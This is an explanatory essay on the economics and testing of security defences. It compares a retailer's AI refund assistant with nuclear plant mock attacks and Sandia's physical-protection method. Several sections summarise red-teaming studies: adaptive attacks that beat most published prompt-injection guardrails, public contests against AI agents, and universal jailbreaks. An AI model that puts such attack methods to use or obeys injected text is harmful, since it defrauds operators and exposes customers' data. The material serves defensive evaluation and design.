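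The ceiling depends on the shape of these curves, in which each dollar must buy less protection than the one before. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the organisation must also find the best set of measures for any budget. Real defences often have to be bought in large increments. In the first table of postures, if *q* is 5%, the baseline posture has an expected loss of $39,000. Moving to the heightened posture costs an extra $20,000, which is 51% of that loss, but is still worthwhile because it saves $22,000.

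Gordon and Loeb's model also has no attacker who reacts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who decides how much to invest. It finds that, over broad ranges of initial vulnerability, the original model's recommended spending is too low and a defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to AI agents. It advises that spending on controls such as human review and automatic cut-offs shouldn't exceed a third of the harm expected from the agent's actions, and calls anything more over-insurance. That limit is too strict for an operator whose attackers adapt, or whose main option is a single large redesign. It argues more soundly that an operator with no record of its agents' actions can't estimate the harm, and so can't tell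 whether it is spending too much or too little. The retailer might reasonably treat 37% as the point at which a manager should ask for a better explanation.

### Harm that falls on other people

These calculations count only the defender's own losses. If a thief copies the retailer's customer records, the customers bear much of the harm through fraud and wasted time. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that Gordon and colleagues extended the model to such outside harm in 2015 and found that counting it raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected outside harm. If the customers' expected losses are $300,000, the best level for everyone could be up to $110,000 higher than the best level for the retailer alone. The retailer has no financial reason to spend the difference unless customers can sue, regulators can fine it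 or buyers go elsewhere.

Even making the operator pay for all the harm it causes doesn't fully solve this, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the payments company is worth $1 million. A strong attacker would bankrupt it under any of the three postures, since even the maximum posture allows a $4 million loss. The owners lose the same $1 million in each case, so baseline is the cheapest posture for them whatever *q* is. But if *q* is 5%, the maximum posture would save the owners and everyone else combined about $1.7 million a year compared with baseline.

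The retailer also has little financial reason to report a new attack to the model's developer, because most of the benefit goes to the developer's other customers.

Insurance could correct some of this if the operator had to carry enough to cover the harm to others and insurers charged less for better defences. If the price doesn't depend on the defences, insurance makes the problem worse. Brown and Cox say the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act weakens infrastructure owners' reason to prepare for an attack by protecting them from losses afterwards. Poorly defended sites may then attract more attacks.

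## What tests show about whether defences will hold

An insurer that wants to charge less for better defences and the retailer choosing between two suppliers both need to compare defences, and both will probably ask for test results. But a test is only an attack by particular people with limited time and knowledge, and a real attacker may have more of both.

Suppose the retailer hires a tester for 40 hours, and the tester finds no way to get an unwarranted refund. If the tester is equally likely to find a weakness in any hour, the retailer can be 95% confident only that finding one takes more than about 13 hours on average. Among ten equally skilled fraudsters searching separately, the first to find a weakness might need little more than an hour on average, and more skilled fraudsters might need less.

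### Twelve defences and attackers who studied them

Researchers who publish a new guardrail have often tested it only against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team's rates are the share of attack goals reached after repeated tries, not the share of messages that got through.

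The team used four families of attack. In all of them, the attacker tries an attack, observes the response and uses it to improve the next attempt. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second model by scoring each of its attempts. Search attacks keep the most promising attempts and vary them. The fourth family is attacks devised by people, for which the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

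| What the defence does | Defences tested | Attack goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Checks text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
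| Runs a hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON failed 76% of the time, or 95% against an attacker who knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, compared with 96% here. An operator that saw only the first figure would have thought the defence stopped nearly all attacks. The two MELON figures also show that secrecy gave little protection, since the attack usually worked even without knowledge of the defence.

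On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants succeeded every time. The human figure combines all the contestants' attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search attack. Still, an operator can't rely on automated testing alone, because the contestants succeeded where the search attack failed.

These results may overstate the risk to the retailer. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a cipher, but a fraudster who can get only $50 at a time may not find a day on a cluster worth paying for. The attack on the filters also used each filter's confidence score, which the retailer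 would never show to a customer.

The team measured each defence alone, but most operators use several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, and conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. They still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers because they take few resources to run. None of the 12 defences was a design like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, so the results don't show how well such designs would perform.

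Vassilev argued mathematically that no finite set of guardrails is complete. Nasr and colleagues drew a more practical conclusion from experiments, that in a good evaluation, testers try as hard as they can to break a defence and fail. Even that result doesn't prove the defence is robust.

### Public contests against agents

A contest brings in far more attackers than a single laboratory can employ. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run two large contests to attack AI agents, sponsored by AISI and leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results of the first, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

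| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks |
| Attackers and prizes | Almost 2,000 people, $171,800 | 464 people, $40,000 |
| Targets | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attackers' access | They could write to the agent or plant text in material it read, and saw the results at once | They could plant text in one place, and knew the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for |
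| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule for its job, for example by leaking private data | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it |

In the first contest, every model failed at least once in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers' headline rate was 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, which can each contain many attempts. Per session, planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%. The refund assistant faces both, since its customers write to it directly and forward other people's messages.

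The organisers then saved some of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single try made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. A fraudster who has a copy of these attacks therefore doesn't need a contestant's skill.

In the second contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 139 tries for an even chance of success against Claude and about eight against Gemini. The difference matters to a retailer that limits messages per sender, but even the lower rate isn't safe, because a fraudster with 1,000 email accounts can make 139 attempts in a few minutes.

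The models didn't become harder to beat as the second contest went on. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout. This suggests that the attackers weren't running out of ideas, but they may instead have been varying the same few. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so two slightly different versions of an attack counted as two successes.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the contestants did. But the contestants had only three weeks and modest prizes, and they couldn't plant a second message after seeing how the agent responded to the first. A determined attacker may not face these limits and could succeed more often than the contestants did.

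The lower rates in the second contest don't prove that models had improved. The contests used different models and denominators, and the second usually required attackers to hide what they had done, which is harder. In both contests, a model's general ability was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, so the retailer shouldn't expect its next upgrade alone to solve the problem.

Developers have begun to build such contests into their routine testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, reports that Gray Swan had held the Arena six times by the end of August, and that its scenarios now focus on irreversible harm such as deleted data or unwanted payments. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on attacks against production agents, which are agents in software that customers use. The bounty should give operators more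 relevant evidence, because an ordinary contest can miss both the protections and the flaws of a finished product.

The contests' organisers share attacks on each developer's models with that developer, which helps it fix the models. A later model may therefore do well against those attacks without being much better at resisting new ones. When a developer's report quotes a low attack success rate, the retailer should check whether the attackers could adapt to the model or were only replaying old attacks.

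### Measuring the effort an attack takes

AISI tries to measure directly how much work a successful attack takes, which a success rate doesn't show. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested.

The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards has varied widely. In one test, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that made a model answer questions about misusing biology. With another leading system, released six months later, AISI needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. In the meantime, companies had added layers of protection, including extra training and classifiers like Anthropic's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these results, AISI's Xander Davies attributed the improvement to targeted investment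 by companies, not to more capable models.

This is the best evidence here that layered defences help. It is consistent with the results of Nasr and colleagues, who asked whether a defence could be broken with ample resources. AISI found that the later system could also be broken, but with about 40 times the effort. Anthropic's paid testers together needed a far longer search to break its final classifier, which suggests that the effort can rise much further.

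At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs about $700, up from $17. That is still within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, but such an amateur probably wouldn't have an expert's skill, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

The comparison covers only two systems and a few testers, so "40 times" shouldn't be taken as a general measure of progress. Seven hours is an upper limit on the time the best attacker would need, because someone has already succeeded in that time and a better attacker might be faster. The test measured only whether the model complied. It didn't check whether the answers were correct or usable, so it doesn't establish that they would help a novice build anything.

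Protection also depends on what the attacker asks for. AISI found it much easier to get other kinds of forbidden request past the safeguards than biological ones, even on the same model. A strong result on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that a retailer's system will resist refund fraud. The developer may have put a lot of work into filters for biological requests and none into filters for fraud.

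### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have spent decades testing defences against human attackers. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage a reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use simulated weapons. The mock team represents the attacker described in the plant's design basis threat, so even a perfect result does not show whether the guards could stop a larger or better-armed group.

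By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers. Lyman (2026) adds in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that plants had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules.

Those failures are stronger evidence because the plants had time to prepare. A plant that can't stop an attack in a week when it expects one will probably do no better on an ordinary night. A pass with advance notice is much less informative, since the extra guards may be gone a month later and the repairs may not have lasted.

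Lyman writes that the industry, embarrassed by the results, pressed the NRC to end the programme, which the agency did in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal objection. After the dispute reached the press, the NRC reinstated the programme. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed, and the agency was close to agreeing when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress required exercises at least every three years and told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

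Plants have done better since, though Lyman estimates that about 5% to 10% still fail each year. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* counts exercises rather than plants. In 2025 the agency ran 33 exercises, mostly two at each site, and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. An exercise was "marginal" if the attackers simulated destroying some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy.

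In 2025, two of 33 exercises were failures, or 6%. If they happened at different sites, 11% of that year's 18 inspections included a failure. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. If there were 18 inspections every year, as in 2025, about one inspection in 18 would have included a failure, which is near the bottom of Lyman's range.

Part of the improvement since 1998 may come from changes in the tests, but Lyman, who has reason to be sceptical, accepts that plants became significantly better. Plants were tested repeatedly and could fail publicly, which gave their owners a reason to fix weaknesses. The lower failure rate is therefore evidence that this kind of testing works, as well as evidence that the guards are effective.

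### Why the NRC is changing the exercises

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running the exercises itself after the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028 (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Each plant will then conduct a single exercise while the NRC observes, and the plants will move away from using the mock attackers and laser equipment that the NRC provides.

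This went further than the agency's staff had asked. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed two NRC-run exercises per inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow route into the plant. The staff wanted plants to have the option of writing the scenarios, but the NRC would choose the targets and the attackers' routes and capabilities, and would approve the finished scenarios.

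The NRC overhauled the inspections partly because a law and a presidential order required it to become more efficient. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* puts the resources needed for the revised security inspections at about half the previous level. The agency also argued that the overhaul would improve the exercises. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that plant staff know their buildings better than the agency does, so involving them would make the scenarios more realistic.

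The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Its staff thought the labels had created a "win or lose" mentality and led to disputes over how to plan the exercises. Simulated weapons and pauses could also distort the result, so a plant might fail for reasons that wouldn't matter in a real attack. In comments that the NRC quotes, the industry supported the change as "a more constructive oversight model" that would concentrate on improving plants' defences.

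People who test their defences to learn can try the attack that worries them most, but fear of a bad mark gives people a reason to argue about the rules or choose an easy scenario. The staff hoped more involvement would lead plants to explore conditions that earlier exercises hadn't tested. An AI operator's engineers can likewise be more candid about a weak filter if finding its flaws doesn't count against them.

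But an exercise that helps a plant learn may be a poor way for anyone else to judge the plant. Gardner reports in *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* that the NRC said moving away from pass or fail would significantly reduce concerns about conflicts of interest. A plant does have less to gain by manipulating a result that nobody records, but the change doesn't help the public find out whether the guards could stop an attack. The agency's yearly count of ineffective exercises will also end, because it will no longer make formal judgements.

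The NRC's own staff foresaw some of these problems. They warned that scenarios could vary in quality from plant to plant, that oversight might look less independent and that plants might seem less accountable for correcting weaknesses. They also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would cap how many of the specified attacker's capabilities one scenario could include. The Department of Energy uses a similar method. A cap can prevent absurdly complicated scenarios, but it also lets plants influence how difficult the test is. This renews the risk that the specified attacker will gradually come to match the one plants can afford to stop.

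Lyman thinks the 2005 law makes the change legally dubious. Orrik had objected to a similar plan about 25 years earlier, calling it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry decided it could afford. Nobody yet knows whether the new exercises will be that weak, but if most plants report good results after 2028, it will be hard to tell whether their guards have improved or the attackers in the exercises have become easier to beat.

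### A test for the refund assistant

The retailer can avoid this confusion by running two kinds of test. Its own engineers can attack the assistant every month to learn about it, with no pass mark. Once or twice a year, outsiders can attack it so managers can judge whether the defences are good enough. The engineers shouldn't choose the outsiders' methods or be able to rule a successful attack unfair.

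A testing firm that gets the same fee whatever it finds, and hopes for another contract next year, has little reason to report weaknesses that would embarrass its customer. The retailer could pay a modest fee plus a bounty for each new kind of weakness. It shouldn't pay a bounty for every successful message, because the firm may submit many versions of the same one.

The outside testers should know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system, because a test should approximate the strongest attacker. This also saves the retailer from paying testers to learn how the assistant behaves, which a fraudster may have spent months doing. A failed attack is more reassuring when the tester had full information than when the tester had to guess.

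How much notice staff get should depend on what the retailer is testing. A $50 cap in the payment system works the same way whether or not anyone expects an attack. An employee who approves refunds may read requests much more carefully when expecting a test, so the retailer should tell only the few people who need to know. It should also stop engineers from tightening the filters just before the test, unless they intend to leave them that way.

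The retailer needs to define a successful attack before the test starts. It could count an unwarranted refund as a partial success if staff notice it before it is paid, and as a full success if it reaches the tester's card. It can verify both from its payment records. Judging text takes more care, since Nasr and colleagues found that AI judges can be fooled and checked their successful attacks by hand.

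Finally, the retailer can give the testers control of the model, which lets them skip the hardest part of the attack. In the redesigned system, the model only fills in a form, so the testers would submit whatever forms they liked and try to get more money or data than an honest customer could. If they fail, and haven't missed a bug in the ordinary code, the result holds regardless of how good they are at fooling a language model or how good fraudsters become at it next year. That code is short enough for a second engineer to read in full, and the retailer can repeat the test whenever someone changes it.

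## What carries over from guarding places to guarding software

The mock attacks on nuclear plants are part of a broader method for protecting places, which Sandia teaches to security staff from around the world. *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a widely used textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia, describes the method. A site has to detect an intruder, delay him, and send a response that can stop him. The method's main contribution is a way to check whether these three steps work together.

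### Detect, delay, respond

Guards can stop an intruder only if the work he has left when he is detected takes longer than they need to reach him. Suppose he sets off a sensor on the fence with 40 minutes of work left, and the guards need 15 minutes to check the alarm and reach him in force. They have 25 minutes to spare. If nothing detects him until he reaches the vault door, with 10 minutes left, they arrive five minutes too late. The walls he cut through earlier may have delayed him by half an hour, but that didn't help the guards because they didn't yet know he was there.

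Designers therefore put delay after detection. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, lists this as a principle, along with "balanced delay", which means no route should be much quicker than the others.

John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a Sandia course, gives the formula for a site's effectiveness:

*P*(effective) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralisation)

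Interruption means that enough guards arrive in time to make the intruder stop and face them. Neutralisation means that they then defeat him. To calculate the chance of interruption, an analyst finds the critical detection point, Sandia's term for the last sensor on the intruder's route that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive, and ignores every sensor after it. The figures below are invented.

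| Sensor | Chance of detecting the intruder | Work he has left | Can the guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Building wall | 60% | 25 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 90% | 10 minutes | No |

The intruder gets past both the fence and the wall undetected 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), so the chance of interruption is 80%. If guards who arrive in time defeat him 90% of the time, the site's effectiveness on this route is 72%. The vault sensor is the best of the three, but it adds nothing because its alarm comes too late for the guards to arrive in time. Six more minutes of delay behind the vault door would give them that time and raise effectiveness to 88%, while the same delay outside the fence would change nothing. Analysts repeat the calculation for every route and rate the whole site by its least effective one.

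Multiplying the chance of interrupting an attack by the chance of winning the fight can mislead if the two don't describe the same attack. The course's slides describe the use of a separate model for each chance as "now-discredited", and the course keeps this method only because students have no time for full simulations. Guards who arrive with a minute to spare may be fewer and worse placed than guards who arrive with 20 minutes, so the chance of winning depends on how the interruption went. Cox objected to the risk formula for a similar reason.

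### Twenty seconds and fifteen minutes

Now suppose a hostile email misleads the original refund assistant, and monitoring software raises an alarm at once. The assistant needs 20 seconds to carry out its remaining actions, while staff need 15 minutes to read the alarm, work out what is happening and stop it. The remaining actions would have to take 45 times as long for staff to finish at the same moment as the assistant. The chance of interrupting this refund is therefore zero, however good the monitoring is, though the alarm can still help staff stop the next one.

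The retailer has to build in the delay. If the payment system holds every refund for an hour, staff have time to stop any fraudulent refund that the monitoring flags in the first 45 minutes. If the monitoring flags 70% of fraudulent refunds in that time and staff correctly cancel 90% of those, effectiveness rises from zero to 63%.

This delay has one advantage over the delay from a vault door. A better saw gets an intruder through a door sooner, but an hour's hold lasts an hour however capable the attacker is, unless the attacker takes over the payment system itself. Filters are worse than doors in this respect, because a filter that takes one attacker a week to beat may take the next no time once the trick is public. Matter describes software that comes with typical delay times for common barriers, which analysts then replace with values from their own site. A similar library for filters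 would therefore go out of date quickly.

The retailer's redesigned system sends refunds in one batch each evening, so staff have only five minutes to catch a fraudster who writes five minutes before the batch. The batch should include only refunds that are at least an hour old. If nobody looks at alarms until 8 a.m., overnight refunds should wait until staff have had an hour at their desks. The delay matters little to honest customers, because card refunds commonly take days to arrive anyway.

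Customer records need a different kind of delay because nobody can cancel a copy that has already left. The retailer can instead limit how fast records leave. If ordinary code lets the assistant open only ten records a minute, an attacker gets 150 before staff respond and would need more than three days to copy 50,000.

The other way to win the race is to respond faster. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that intrusions by AI attack software can go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes. In it, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. People spend most of that hour deciding, and the retailer can settle much of this beforehand, for example by letting the engineer on call stop the assistant without anyone else's approval. The Cloud Security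 Alliance, an industry body that held a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, also counts slow approval chains among the hardest gaps to close.

### When failure costs the attacker almost nothing

Guards at a nuclear plant can plan for one attempt, because an intruder who fails will probably be dead or in prison. The refund assistant has to withstand repeated attempts, since a fraudster who fails can write another email.

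If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 0.1% a try, which would be superb for a guarded site, this gives:

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

To keep the chance at 5% over 1,000 tries, the retailer would have to let through no more than about one try in 19,500.

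Tries are "independent" when knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real tries are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same email to the same filter 1,000 times will get the same result nearly every time, which is much less dangerous than the formula implies.

The chance of a successful fraud also depends on whether the attempts come from many people or one. Suppose one fraudster in 100 has a method that works 10% of the time, and the others have no working method. The average success rate is still 0.1%. If 1,000 different people each try once, the chance of at least one success is 63%, as before. If one person picked at random tries 1,000 times, the chance is only about 1%, because there is only a 1% chance that this person has the method. A retailer that knows only the average can't tell these cases apart.

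Repeated tries are more dangerous when the attacker learns from them. An attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try needs about 690 tries to reach an even chance of success if he learns nothing, but only about 210 if each failure raises his chance by 1% of its current value. TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, by an executive at the security company Dream, describes attack software that worked this way against governments in Asia. When a route failed, the software looked up weaknesses relevant to the target's systems and tried again. It ran twelve waves of attacks in about four days and took over 85 government accounts. This is a vendor's account of its own discovery, but the method is simple enough to be plausible.

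Defenders learn too, and can end a run of attempts by closing the account or fixing the weakness. The NCSC's November advice covers both how often attackers try and what they learn. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it recommends slowing sign-ups that use disposable email addresses, and writing error messages that contain nothing an attacking agent could use to plan its next move. The refund assistant could send the same acknowledgement whether or not a filter has flagged the email. The retailer could also allow only three requests per order, so that 1,000 tries would take 334 orders.

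### One weakness in many places

An email that misleads a model may work the same day against every operator that uses it, whereas a plan for breaking into one nuclear plant is of limited use at another because the walls and guards are different.

Suppose ten retailers each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that all ten are breached in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If every breach would come from a single flaw in a model they share, the chance is 5%. Each retailer's own risk is 5% either way, so it has little reason to worry about the difference. But the model's developer, an insurer or an incident response firm could have ten customers in trouble at once. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance found response teams in this position, built for one incident but facing attacks on several sites.

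*Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security*, by the research consultancy Forrester, concludes from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affair that companies now depend on safeguards they don't operate. A standby supplier helps less with an attack than with an outage, because many of the attacks saved from the public contests worked on several developers' models.

Sharing a model also weakens layers of defence within one company. Suppose the retailer uses one copy of a model to read emails and another to check the first one's work, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If both copies miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second copy adds cost but no protection. A fence and a camera seldom fail for the same reason. The nearest equivalent for the refund assistant is ordinary code that checks refunds against the order record.

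### An intruder who starts inside

Sandia's analysts draw a site as a series of areas around the target, with a layer of protection between each area and the next. They trace every route an intruder might take to the target and, if he means to steal something, every route out. He can combine any way in with any way out, so ten ways in and ten ways out make 100 complete routes. The analysts also look for what they call jumps, where an intruder could skip an area. For example, if a corridor shares a wall with the vault, he could go through the wall and avoid the guarded room between them.

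Software engineers can do much the same. The retailer might discover that an old reporting tool still has a login with direct access to the customer database, bypassing everything built around the assistant. Tracing the ways out is just as useful, because stolen records have to leave by some route, and the retailer can narrow it. Roth calls for "defensive minimalism", which means keeping an open port, add-on or long-lived password only if there is a good reason for it, much as a plant's designers would question an extra door.

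The comparison with a site plan fails at the inbox, because strangers at a physical site start outside and have to work their way in, while the refund assistant's job is to take in strangers' messages. A plant may have a strip of ground 50 to 100 feet wide between two fences, where nobody has an ordinary reason to be, so its sensors can treat any movement as suspicious. An inbox has no such strip, since hostile emails arrive in the same place as genuine ones. The planted logins that the NCSC recommends can serve this purpose further inside the system, because nobody has an ordinary reason to use them. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's national cyber security centre expects attacking agents to trigger such decoys because they currently put speed before stealth. The Cloud Security Alliance warns, however, that the decoys will have to change as the attack tools do.

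A misled assistant is more like an insider than an intruder. Matter calls insiders formidable because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of a site's protection, and the course analyses them separately, whether they act alone or with outsiders. The assistant has legitimate access to the refund system and works for the attacker only while the attacker's text is influencing it. Limiting an insider's access has an equivalent here, but background checks do not.

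Guards can also end an attack in ways that the retailer's staff can't. Sandia defines a neutralised intruder as one who has surrendered, run away, or been captured or killed. Staff can close an account or cancel a login, but the person behind it is still free and usually unidentified. Striking back is riskier because the attack may be coming through an innocent company's computer. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, warns that even automatic blocking or rerouting can have effects in other countries, while the rules for assigning responsibility depend on identifying what a person intended.

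### What software can do that a site cannot

Software also has some advantages for defenders. The retailer can record every email, every use of a tool and every refund, then replay an attack step by step to see where it worked. Few physical sites will have such a complete record of a break-in. The retailer has to keep the records where the assistant can't change them.

Developers can also fix a weakness everywhere at once, whereas thickening a plant's wall requires construction work. This matters more as attacks get faster. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of five allied countries warned that defenders can no longer wait weeks to install fixes, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks*. But a faulty fix also spreads everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

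Staff can undo some damage to software systems by cancelling a held refund or restoring an altered order from a copy, but a plant can't restore a wrecked pump this way. Staff can't undo the theft of records, and they can restore data only if the copies survive the attack. Josh Langley of Iron Mountain, quoted in Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026), warns that backups connected to live systems can become targets. His company sells storage, but his advice to keep some copies separate and test them is sound.

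Finally, engineers can rehearse attacks on a copy of the system. A plant can only stage a mock assault, but the retailer can fill a copy with invented customers and attack it all night. The NCSC also wants organisations to practise recovery by rehearsing shutdowns and restarts and rebuilding systems from backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. The retailer would learn from one afternoon of practice whether its staff really need 15 minutes or closer to 50.

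### Why defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why letting software respond when people are too slow is harder than it sounds. He began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, but a defender also has to satisfy colleagues that blocking a connection or changing a setting won't disrupt the business.

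ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon called this an "inconvenient truth", because it suggests that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. When Chismon wrote, nobody had yet seen attacks rise as sharply as the number of software fixes, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later the NCSC described a wave of automated attacks that had begun that September.

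Chismon proposed starting with the least risky actions, which often means software that only advises a person. The NCSC's framework rates an action on its potency and scope, how critical the affected system is, how confident the defender is in the rollout, and how easily the defender can recover. He also wants research into how to prove that an action is low-risk. For example, before software blocks an unfamiliar connection, it should be able to show that the organisation knows every route its customers use.

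Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* collected replies mostly from security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that attackers are constrained too, since an agent that hits the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its owner arrested. The risk of arrest is a real constraint on a domestic fraudster, but a weak one on someone who works for a state or lives beyond the reach of the police. Like Chismon, Krell suggests that organisations should approve classes of small, reversible actions in advance and keep people in charge of the rest.

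Small actions are much easier to automate because false alarms cause less disruption. Suppose the retailer gets 2,000 emails a day and its monitoring wrongly flags 1% of them, or 20 a day. If each false alarm stops the assistant for the 15 minutes staff need to investigate, the assistant is out of service for five hours a day. If each one only delays a single refund, at most 20 customers wait a little longer.

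*Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for deciding how far AI may act alone in security work, distinguishes between a person who approves each action, one who handles exceptions and one who checks afterwards. The retailer might divide its responses like this:

| Response to an alarm | What a false alarm costs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one refund on hold | One customer waits | Software, and staff check a sample afterwards |
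| Send one customer's emails to staff | A few minutes of work | Software, and staff handle exceptions |
| Cancel the assistant's login to the refund system | All automatic refunds stop | The engineer on call |
| Restore the order database from yesterday's copy | A day of genuine orders may disappear | An engineer and a director |

The response in the top row largely solves the problem of slow staff. If a flagged refund stays on hold until someone clears it, it doesn't matter whether that takes 15 minutes or all night. An alarm at any point in the hour is early enough. The software doesn't have to understand the attack or take anything offline, and a mistake is easy to fix.

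### Which practices to keep

| Practice at a guarded site | Does it work for an AI system? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the attacker's remaining time with the response time | Yes | Nothing |
| Putting delay after detection | Yes | Nothing, though the delay is a timed hold or a speed limit |
| Rating the defence by its weakest route | Yes | Nothing |
| Using several layers | With changes | The layers must not depend on the same model |
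| Sending guards | With changes | Software takes small, reversible steps and people take the large ones |
| Alert levels, random checks and exercises | With changes | Triggers and odds must allow for attackers who can try again, and engineers can rehearse on copies |
| Rating a barrier once and relying on the figure | Only for limits in ordinary code | Filters need retesting whenever attackers or models change |
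| Counting on capture to prevent a second attempt | No | The retailer has to limit attempts and losses instead |
| Keeping strangers outside a perimeter | No | The assistant has to read what strangers write |

Sandia's formula needs the most care because it suits targets where one success is a disaster, such as a reactor or the whole customer database. For refunds, the total loss matters more than whether any one request succeeds. With an hour's hold and an effectiveness of 63%, a fraudster who sends enough $50 requests is almost certain to get one paid, but the daily cap of $8,000 allows him at most 160 refunds. About 59 of those would get through, for a loss of about $3,000. The retailer can probably survive that, and after cancelling the other 101, staff will have noticed that something is wrong.
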